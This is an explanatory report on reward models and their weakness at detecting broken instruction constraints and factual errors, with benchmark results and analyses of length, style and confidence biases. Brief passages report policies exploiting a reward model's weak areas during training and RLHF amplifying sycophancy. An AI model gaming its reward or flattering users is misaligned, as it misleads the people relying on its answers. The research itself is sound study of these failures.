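# Reward models on instruction constraints and factual accuracy, and whether language-model verifiers do better

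## What does a reward model do, and what counts as a constraint or a factual error?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models need this estimate because nobody can write down a formula for a good response, but people can usually say which of two responses they prefer. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

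A reward model's score can mislead even on a small request. Suppose a user writes: "In at most 60 words and exactly three bullet points, say who discovered penicillin and when." Response A is fluent and credits Alexander Fleming, but it runs to 85 words in four bullets and dates the discovery to 1938. That date is wrong but plausible, because an Oxford team under Howard Florey began working on penicillin in 1939 and developed it into a medicine. Response B is plainly written and correct, with three short bullets that give Fleming's name, the year 1928 and the place, St Mary's Hospital in London.

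The two responses are fictional, but they follow a pattern that *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. A reward model may score the longer, better-styled response higher even though it gets facts wrong and breaks instructions. Several benchmarks have measured this weakness.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label can come from a person, another language model or a check against a known answer, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test set for reward models. An annotator who ranks more than two responses produces several pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. A generic reward model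 learns from pairs that span many kinds of task, such as chat, mathematics and safety, and gives each response one overall score.

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes:

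P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model gives Response A a score of 2.0 and Response B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A would win about 73 comparisons in 100.

Training compares this prediction with the label. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome:

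loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator counted the words, looked up the date and chose B, the model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. The training algorithm changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which in the second case means raising B's score relative to A's. In practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

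The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 0.73. A score of 2.0 therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good enough, and it does not show whether an answer about penicillin is better than a cover letter that also scored 2.0. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists as one weakness of learned rewards that Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only when comparing answers to the same prompt.

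### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The language model being scored, called the policy, writes n responses to the same prompt. The reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. The policy's weights don't change. Peng and colleagues used 32 responses per instruction in their tests. If the only responses were A and B, with the scores above, the user would get A, which contains the wrong date.

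A reward model can also label training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. For each pair, DPO takes the policy's probability of writing the response and divides it by the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form:

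loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β is a setting that controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. Lambert points out that the scaled log-ratio serves as the score, so DPO fits a reward model implicitly and does not need a separate one. The pairs still need labels, and a reward model is a cheap way to provide them. One can sample several responses, then take a high-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. If the reward model scores A above B, the labels are reversed, and the policy trains on the mislabelled pair.

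Reinforcement learning uses the score most directly. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ.

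In some tasks, a check can replace the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reward is typically 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the check is whether the final answer equals 77. A check can also work when there are many right answers. For example, a program can test whether a response has exactly three bullets, whatever they contain.

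### Four kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Input | Output | Training for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reward model | A prompt and one response | One number | Preference pairs from many tasks, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss |
| Generative reward model | A prompt and one or more responses | A written judgement with a score or a verdict | Further training of a language model on judging |
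| LLM judge | The same, plus instructions on how to judge | A score or a verdict, often with an explanation | None; a general language model follows the instructions |
| Verifier | A response and one stated property, sometimes with evidence | Usually pass or fail | None for a program; prompting or training for a language model |

The first two rows differ in architecture. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls a reward model discriminative if it has an added layer that outputs a number, and generative if it uses a language model's ordinary ability to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The generative model that *GRAM* (2025) describes receives two responses and predicts a single label for the pair, while others write out a long chain of reasoning first.

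An LLM judge needs only a prompt. A well-known prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the length and order of the responses, and to end by choosing one response or declaring a tie. Generative reward models grew out of this practice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces their development from prompt engineering through fine-tuning and DPO to RLVR, which can reward a judge for reaching the correct verdict.

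Papers differ on which evaluators they call reward models and which they call judges. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as the same thing, and Peng and colleagues count GPT-4o, a general model they only prompted, as a generative reward model. Wen, Niu and colleagues, in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), separate prompted general models from dedicated reward models. Malik and colleagues classify the evaluator LMUnit as a language-model judge, while Wen and colleagues list it as a discriminative reward model. A claim that "reward models" do worse than "judges" therefore depends partly on how the models were classified.

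A verifier has a narrower job than any of these. For the penicillin request, one verifier could count words, another could count bullets and a third could check the date. The word counter returns 0 for A and 1 for B without assessing the date or the prose. A more elaborate kind, the verifier agent, chains several language-model steps and uses tools. The one that Peng and colleagues built for instructions extracts the constraints from the request, writes a Python script to test each one and runs the scripts.

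### Constraints and factual errors

A constraint is a requirement that the request places on the response. Peng and colleagues separate hard constraints, which concern surface form and can be checked objectively, from soft constraints, which concern meaning or style. The 60-word limit and the three bullets are hard constraints, while "Make it suitable for a nervous ten-year-old" would be a soft one. Other hard constraints, from *RewardBench 2*, include ending every sentence with an emoji and answering without the letter "u". The distinction is about how to check a requirement rather than how important it is, and a user may care more about the tone than about the word count.

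Wen and colleagues use a finer scheme with seven categories: numerical, format, content, linguistic, style, situation and action. They turn each instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions and score a response by the share answered "yes". The questions for the penicillin request might be whether the response has at most 60 words, has exactly three bullets, names a discoverer and gives a year. B scores 4 out of 4. A scores 2 out of 4, and one of those points is for giving a year, even though the year is false.

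Averages of this kind can also hide the fact that two responses fail different constraints. A response with three bullets and 70 words ties with one that has four bullets and 50 words, and nothing in the request determines which failure is worse. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem in their reference rankings by counting one response as better only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. This rule ranks B above A and leaves the 70-word and 50-word responses unranked.

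A factual error is a false claim about the world. It can be small and easy to miss. In one *RewardBench 2* example, a response comparing two formats of cricket includes a fictitious "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in an otherwise ordinary explanation.

Factual error is different from unfaithfulness, which means departing from a document or other context that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example. If the supplied text states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but unfaithful. Similarly, if the user asks for a summary of a school handout that gives the penicillin date as 1938, A's date is faithful to the handout even though it is false, and B's true date is unfaithful.

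The two errors need different checks. A faithfulness checker is given the relevant document, while a fact checker needs a source of truth from outside the conversation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cites this requirement as a reason to treat factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. The fact checker has to search for evidence or rely on what a language model learned in training, and either can be wrong.

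The word "hallucination" often covers both errors, and its subtypes don't help much because papers define them differently. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines an "extrinsic" hallucination as added content that the supplied source does not support, while *The Map of Misbelief* defines it as content not grounded in the model's training data. An evaluator that does well on a hallucination test may therefore still miss the wrong date in Response A.

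### How benchmarks grade an evaluator

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the evaluator ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. Peng and colleagues built IFBench (pairs), a set of 444 instruction-following pairs in which the chosen response satisfies every constraint and the rejected one does not. The rejected response violates one constraint in 264 pairs, two in 133, and three or more in 47. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has an unrelated benchmark of the same name, IFBench (Ai2), which tests how well policies follow unfamiliar constraints.

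*RewardBench 2* mostly uses best-of-4 accuracy. Each item has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the evaluator succeeds only if it ranks the correct one first. Guessing gives 25%, compared with 50% on pairs, so the two kinds of percentage are not directly comparable. As a rough conversion, 40% on best-of-4 corresponds to 60% on pairs, since each is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. The benchmark's instruction-following part has only 160 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and a gap of two or three points between evaluators means little.

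Kendall correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of response pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four responses form six pairs, so an evaluator that orders five correctly and one incorrectly scores (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Scores range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, with 0 for unrelated rankings. Without ties, a correlation of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. Wen and colleagues use a version that corrects for ties, and their human annotators reached 0.755, which is a more realistic upper limit than 1. They chose rankings because reinforcement learning uses the relative quality of several responses, and a test of whether an evaluator picks the best response doesn't measure how it orders the rest.

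A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it will perform in some uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between average benchmark score and average task result. They also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The benchmark helped identify the weak ones, but reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different line of base models than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

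## How much accuracy do generic reward models lose on constraints and facts?

RewardBench 2 gives the most direct comparison, because it tests the same evaluators on constraints, facts and safety in the same best-of-4 format, where guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues list scores for 21 of the strongest evaluators, which include both generic reward models and LLM judges. The median score is 92% on safety, 76% on factuality and 45% on constraints. The loss is therefore large on constraints and smaller on facts, although the factuality set probably understates the loss on facts.

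### How the two test sets work

The constraint set, called Precise Instruction Following, has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues took real requests that chatbot users had agreed to share and added to each one a constraint from the list behind IFBench (Ai2). They dropped combinations that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names in a request unrelated to programming. Language models wrote responses, and a small program for each constraint checked which ones obeyed it. Each item has one response that passes and three that fail.

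All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, which keeps the quality of the answers roughly equal. This matters because the set tests both answering the request and obeying the constraint, and it isn't clear whether a poor answer that obeys should beat a good one that doesn't. For the same reason, the team removed the harshest constraints, including one that required each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the correct response.

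The factuality set has 475 prompts. No program can label the responses as accurate or inaccurate, so Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to do it. They built each item from one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, then had a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pick the most accurate of the four. They discarded the roughly 30% of items where Claude didn't pick the response GPT-4o had labeled accurate.

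Some of the inaccurate responses contain mistakes that a model made on its own. The others, slightly more than half of the set, come from a model instructed to make subtle factual errors. The unprompted mistakes were harder for reward models to detect, so a test with only those mistakes would probably have produced lower scores.

### What the evaluators scored

These are nine of the 21 results, in per cent:

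| Evaluator | Type | Constraints | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Generic reward model | 66.3 | 84.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 61.9 | 75.5 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 57.5 | 67.4 | 90.9 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Papers classify it differently | 54.4 | 87.2 | 91.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 54.4 | 73.3 | 90.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Generic reward model | 42.5 | 69.9 | 93.3 |
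| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 41.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Generic reward model | 41.9 | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Generic reward model | 37.5 | 76.7 | 96.9 |

The best evaluator on constraints prefers a response that breaks the rule on one item in three, but it fails on only about one safety item in thirty. The other 14 generic reward models in the full list score between 35% and 51% on constraints. Malik and colleagues say in their introduction that leading models score below 40%, but only three of the 21 models in their results do.

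Safety items may be easier than constraint items, so the gap between those two columns only loosely measures the accuracy lost on constraints. The checking programs are a firmer baseline. They set the labels, so they score 100% by definition, and they take almost no compute to run. The best reward model scores 34 points lower than they do, and the median evaluator scores 55 points lower.

The set is too small to rank the leaders, since a score of 66% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Skywork's seven-item lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be chance, but the 24-point gap between the two Skywork models built on Llama-3.1-8B is too large to be chance. The LLM judges in the table date from 2025, and judges based on current models may do considerably better.

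On factuality, some generic reward models beat much larger general models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margin of error is about 3 points, so only the lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does well on constraints, has the lowest factuality score of the 21 models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.3% is odd because the same model helped set the labels. The set includes only items where it had agreed with GPT-4o about which response was most accurate. As a judge in the benchmark, it was instead asked to choose the best response or rate each one from 1 to 10. Some of its errors may be random variation between runs, but the result also suggests that a judge can recognise the accurate response when asked about accuracy and still choose a different one when asked about general quality.

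Labels that depend on two models agreeing also leave out errors that both miss. GPT-4o and Claude would probably both notice a wrong date for the discovery of penicillin. If a response gave a wrong date for an obscure local election, both might accept it, and the item could enter the set with the false response labelled as correct. The factuality scores therefore measure how well evaluators find errors that strong language models could find without looking anything up.

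### When the wrong answer looks better

The responses in RewardBench 2 vary in length and formatting, but not systematically. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both systematically to separate an evaluator's sensitivity to errors from its style preferences. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version's score to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct explanation has a 50.25% chance of being preferred to the short false version, and the longer false version has a 54.5% chance of being preferred to the correct explanation.

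The chat part of RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect factual errors. GPT-4o answered factual questions, then rewrote its answers to include errors, under a prompt designed to override its training. Human annotators checked that the originals were correct and the rewrites wrong, which left 183 questions. (One table in the paper gives 129, but the published percentages fit only 183.) Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other Markdown formatting.

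Three correct and three incorrect versions make nine comparisons per question. In three of them the styles match, and Liu and colleagues call this the normal setting. In the easy setting the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard setting the incorrect one does. These are some of the results on factual errors, in per cent:

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
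| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1 | 75.4 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 80.0 | 94.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 18.6 | 72.1 | 93.3 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | 10.8 | 63.2 | 93.4 |
| SteerLM-70B | 68.9 | 60.5 | 41.4 |

A score below 50% is evidence of bias. An evaluator that cannot detect the error scores about 50% by guessing, and adding random noise to a good evaluator lowers its accuracy towards 50% but not below it. An evaluator that scores 33.9% must systematically favor the wrong answer, and reversing its verdicts would give 66.1% accuracy. The score is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than four standard errors below 50% even if each question counts only once.

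The three settings also allow a rough estimate of how much style matters. Suppose that being correct adds *a* to the difference between two scores, that having the more elaborate style adds *b*, and that everything else varies randomly along the Bradley–Terry curve σ. Then:

normal accuracy = σ(a), easy accuracy = σ(a + b), hard accuracy = σ(a − b)

For the Skywork model, the normal setting gives *a* ≈ 1.4. Using that value, the easy setting gives *b* ≈ 1.5 and the hard setting gives *b* ≈ 2.1. These estimates of *b* differ, so *a* and *b* describe the scores only approximately. Both estimates are larger than *a*, which means that on these questions a more elaborate style changed the score more than correctness did.

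SteerLM-70B has the opposite bias. It does best when the plain answer is correct and falls below chance when the elaborate answer is correct, so its high score in the hard setting doesn't show that it finds errors well. An evaluator that judged substance alone would score about the same in all three settings.

Style matters much less when the difference in substance is obvious. In RM-Bench's hard setting, the Skywork model scores 97.2% on the part where the correct response refuses a harmful request, but only 28.4% in mathematics. Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-340B-Reward, which rates correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness ratings clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety. In mathematics and code, the ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

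RM-Bench has its own weakness because its factual errors are artificial. GPT-4o inserted them on request, and the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens, against 351 for the detailed correct ones. A reward model that tends to score longer answers higher is therefore at a slight disadvantage even in the normal setting.

### Errors that models make unprompted

Two other benchmarks use mistakes that language models made while trying to answer correctly. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took difficult questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Both responses come from the same model, so they look much alike. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, with exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry,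 and the rest test reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Five reward models scored between 59% and 64% overall, and between 56% and 63% on knowledge. GPT-4o as a judge scored 56.6% overall and 50.6% on knowledge, but the scoring rules favor the reward models. Tan and colleagues ran each LLM judge twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed randomly each time would be right both times on only 25% of pairs. A reward model would get 50% by guessing, because it scores each response separately and order cannot affect it. GPT-4o is therefore further above its guessing rate than the reward models are above theirs.

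Judges that reason at length before answering did much better overall, but their advantage was smaller on knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 100% on coding, 89.8% on reasoning and 67.5% on knowledge. Thinking for longer may not help a judge that never learned the relevant fact. Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves, and a model's overall accuracy as a judge was usually close to its accuracy in answering. GPT-4o, for example, answered 54.6% correctly and judged 56.6% correctly.

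The nearest equivalent for constraints is part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). This part uses prompts from IFEval, an older benchmark whose instructions a program can check. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, and the program marked each response right or wrong. Frick and colleagues removed most prompts whose responses were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, then drew five pairs for each remaining prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

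| Evaluator | Constraints (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 64 | 73 | 67 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 63 | 65 | 70 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 62 | 79 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 as judge | 58 | 86 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 56 | 81 | 71 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 54 |
| Length only | 52 | 50 | 48 |

These constraint scores are very low, since guessing gives 50%. The best reward model is 14 points above guessing, and the worst is only two points above a baseline that uses length alone. The LLM judges score within the reward models' range. Claude 3.5 chose the correct solution to a competition mathematics problem 86% of the time, but chose the response that followed an explicit instruction only 58% of the time. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain this gap, since many of the instructions are far simpler than the mathematics.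 Frick and colleagues prompted the judge for an overall verdict, and it may not have checked the instruction at all.

PPE and RewardBench 2 give similar results on constraints, although they use different prompts, constraints and formats. By the rough conversion between best-of-4 and pairwise scores, the RewardBench 2 median of 45% corresponds to about 63% on pairs, near the top of the PPE range. RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench differ on facts. The RewardBench 2 median of 76% corresponds to about 84% on pairs, well above the 56–63% that reward models score on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. The JudgeBench questions are harder, and their labels come from answer keys, so they can include errors that GPT-4o and Claude would both miss and that RewardBench 2 would therefore not label as errors.

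### Scores from 2026

By September 2026, reward models had improved on correctness in general. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 existing evaluators with a new design that produces a range of possible scores for each response. The strongest of the 19, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from 2025, averaged 82.6% on RM-Bench, where the best model in 2024 had 70.1%, and scored 73.4% on JudgeBench, where the best reward model had 64.3%. Many of these figures come from a 2025 paper, and some older models' RM-Bench averages differ from the original ones by up to five points, which is less than the improvement.

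A reward model could still be biased towards style despite the higher RM-Bench average. A model that scored 100% in the easy setting, 90% in the normal setting and 58% in the hard setting would also average about 82.7%.

There is less sign of progress on constraints. Wang and colleagues report that six existing reward models score between 53.8% and 64.0% on the IFEval part of PPE, while their own two models score 60.1% and 61.5%. The highest score is still that of InternLM2-7B-Reward, a 2024 model. The comparison omits the newer Skywork model, which might have done better, given that the Llama-based model in the same series scored 66.3% on RewardBench 2.

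Wang and colleagues also used their new design to test whether a reward model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. They had the model pick the best of several responses, then set aside the 30% of cases where it was least certain. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose by 6.2 points in mathematics but by only 1.4 points on IFEval, so the model's uncertainty was of little use for finding its mistakes about constraints.

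RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, remains in use. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the title *RewardEval*. A Stanford database with results for 188 evaluators lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning that scores can still rise.

### Do the scores predict results in use?

Reward model benchmark scores mostly predict best-of-n performance. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and average performance on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and general chat. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality correlated most strongly with performance. However, the benchmark predicted performance less well on two of the tasks, IFEval, which tests instruction constraints, and PopQA, a set of short factual questions. A high average score is therefore least informative about following constraints and getting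 facts right.

The result also depends on a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues generated the 16 candidate responses with an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet received preference training. They had tried stronger models, but those answered correctly so often that the choice of reward model made little difference.

The 17 reinforcement-learning runs gave different results. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

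| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy's model family and training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different base model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed labels, as a control | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

The best policy came from a matched reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies, although they were the best of all 17 at best-of-n selection. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model did not remove this gap.

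One likely reason is that during PPO the reward model increasingly scores answers that its own mistakes helped produce. Best-of-n has no such feedback loop, and a benchmark with fixed responses cannot test for one. Malik and colleagues don't show exactly why the match between reward model and policy matters. They also report only an average over nine tasks, so their results don't show whether a reward model with a low constraint score produces a policy that breaks more constraints.

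Other benchmarks have similar limits. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the results of PPO training, but they used only four reward models and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label response pairs, trained a copy of the same language model with DPO on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 human votes comparing the resulting policies. Five policies scored above the original model, and the other four were no better than it.

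Frick and colleagues also tested which summary of a reward model's scores best predicted those votes. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest prompt categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. The evidence is thin because it covers only nine reward models, but if they are right, a low score on constraints could do more damage than its share of a benchmark average implies.

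## Why does a single learned score miss violated constraints and false claims?

Researchers have proposed five causes: biased labels, preference pairs that seldom isolate one constraint, the compression of several qualities into one number, the difficulty of counting in a single pass, and missing knowledge. Experiments support some better than others. None of the studies below measures all five in the same reward model, so judging their relative importance requires some inference.

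### Annotators overlook errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what an overall rating captures. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same responses for ten kinds of error, including false claims and broken format or length requirements. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

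A second experiment tested whether annotators notice factual errors at all. Hidden instructions made the models answer assertively or hesitantly, and the three researchers checked a sample of the responses themselves. These are the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error, in per cent:

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No style instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
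| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The percentages imply that the researchers checked only 50 to 60 responses per style, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the crowdworkers found errors in assertive responses at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The crowdworkers' instructions were to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, which suggests a typical pair took under three minutes.

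The crowdworkers reported slightly more broken format and length requirements than the researchers did, and assertiveness had no significant effect on these reports. Biased labels therefore explain missed factual errors better than missed constraint violations. However, the prompts asked for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so probably few of them set a precise limit.

Length has a more complicated effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and measured how closely the scores followed length among responses to the same prompt:

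| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs in which the longer response won | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 |

One reward model had the strongest preference for longer responses even though its training dataset had the weakest. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the model's scores for the two responses in each pair during training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. Where it was large, the longer response usually had the higher score, even when the label favoured the shorter one. Length seems to dominate because it is easy to learn and most other reasons for preferring a response are hard to learn.

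When the data was balanced so that longer responses no longer won more often, the correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack. Accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found similar amplification for other features. They rewrote responses to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as constant as they could. On these pairs, the added feature correlated weakly and negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the choices of reward models (+0.36). The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

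Developers can remove some of these biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including recent ones whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity. Several of the newer models underrate a correct mathematics answer when it is wordy. All five are still biased towards confidence, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure". Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

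Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted a penalty for each token. The responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. Shorter answers may also leave less room to reason, so the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy.

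A related bias favours agreement with the user over truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that, assuming unlimited data and a very flexible reward model, the direction in which training moves the policy depends only on whether annotators, on average, favour agreeing answers over true ones. Why they would do so is still conjecture. One suggestion is that people like answers that match their own views. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

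### Few preference pairs isolate one constraint

Even perfect labels teach a reward model nothing about a constraint if the two responses don't differ on it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and one feature f is 1 if the response obeys the word limit and 0 if it doesn't. For one pair, the Bradley–Terry loss changes with the weight w on that feature as follows:

∂loss/∂w = −(1 − P(chosen preferred)) · [f(chosen) − f(rejected)]

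If both responses obey the limit, or both break it, the bracket is zero and training on that pair leaves w unchanged. If they differ in obedience and in tone, detail and accuracy, the same factor 1 − P multiplies every difference, so all the weights change at once and other pairs are needed to separate them. This is a simplification, because real reward models learn their own internal features.

Training on a preference pair can even discourage obeying some constraints. In an example from *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), the chosen response obeys constraints A, B, C and D, and the rejected one obeys D, E and F. The chosen response obeys more constraints, but training on the pair lowers the weights on E and F, which only the rejected response obeys. The paper proposes editing the prompt to reverse each constraint that the chosen response breaks, so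 that the chosen response obeys all of them.

Existing datasets seem to contain little of this detail. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. In the seven datasets it covers, a small number of features account for most of the signal. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. One of these concepts was writing several paragraphs with headers. A reward model that learns mostly such broad traits from preference pairs probably learns little about a ban on the letter "u".

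More pairs of the same kind would not necessarily help. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, however many there are. If the response that follows the instructions is also the better written one in every pair, a score for good writing fits the labels as well as a score for following instructions.

Results on IFBench (pairs) fit the coverage argument but do not single it out. These are accuracies from Peng and colleagues, in per cent, by the number of constraints that the rejected response breaks:

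| Evaluator | Three or more | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 85.1 | 66.2 | 54.4 |

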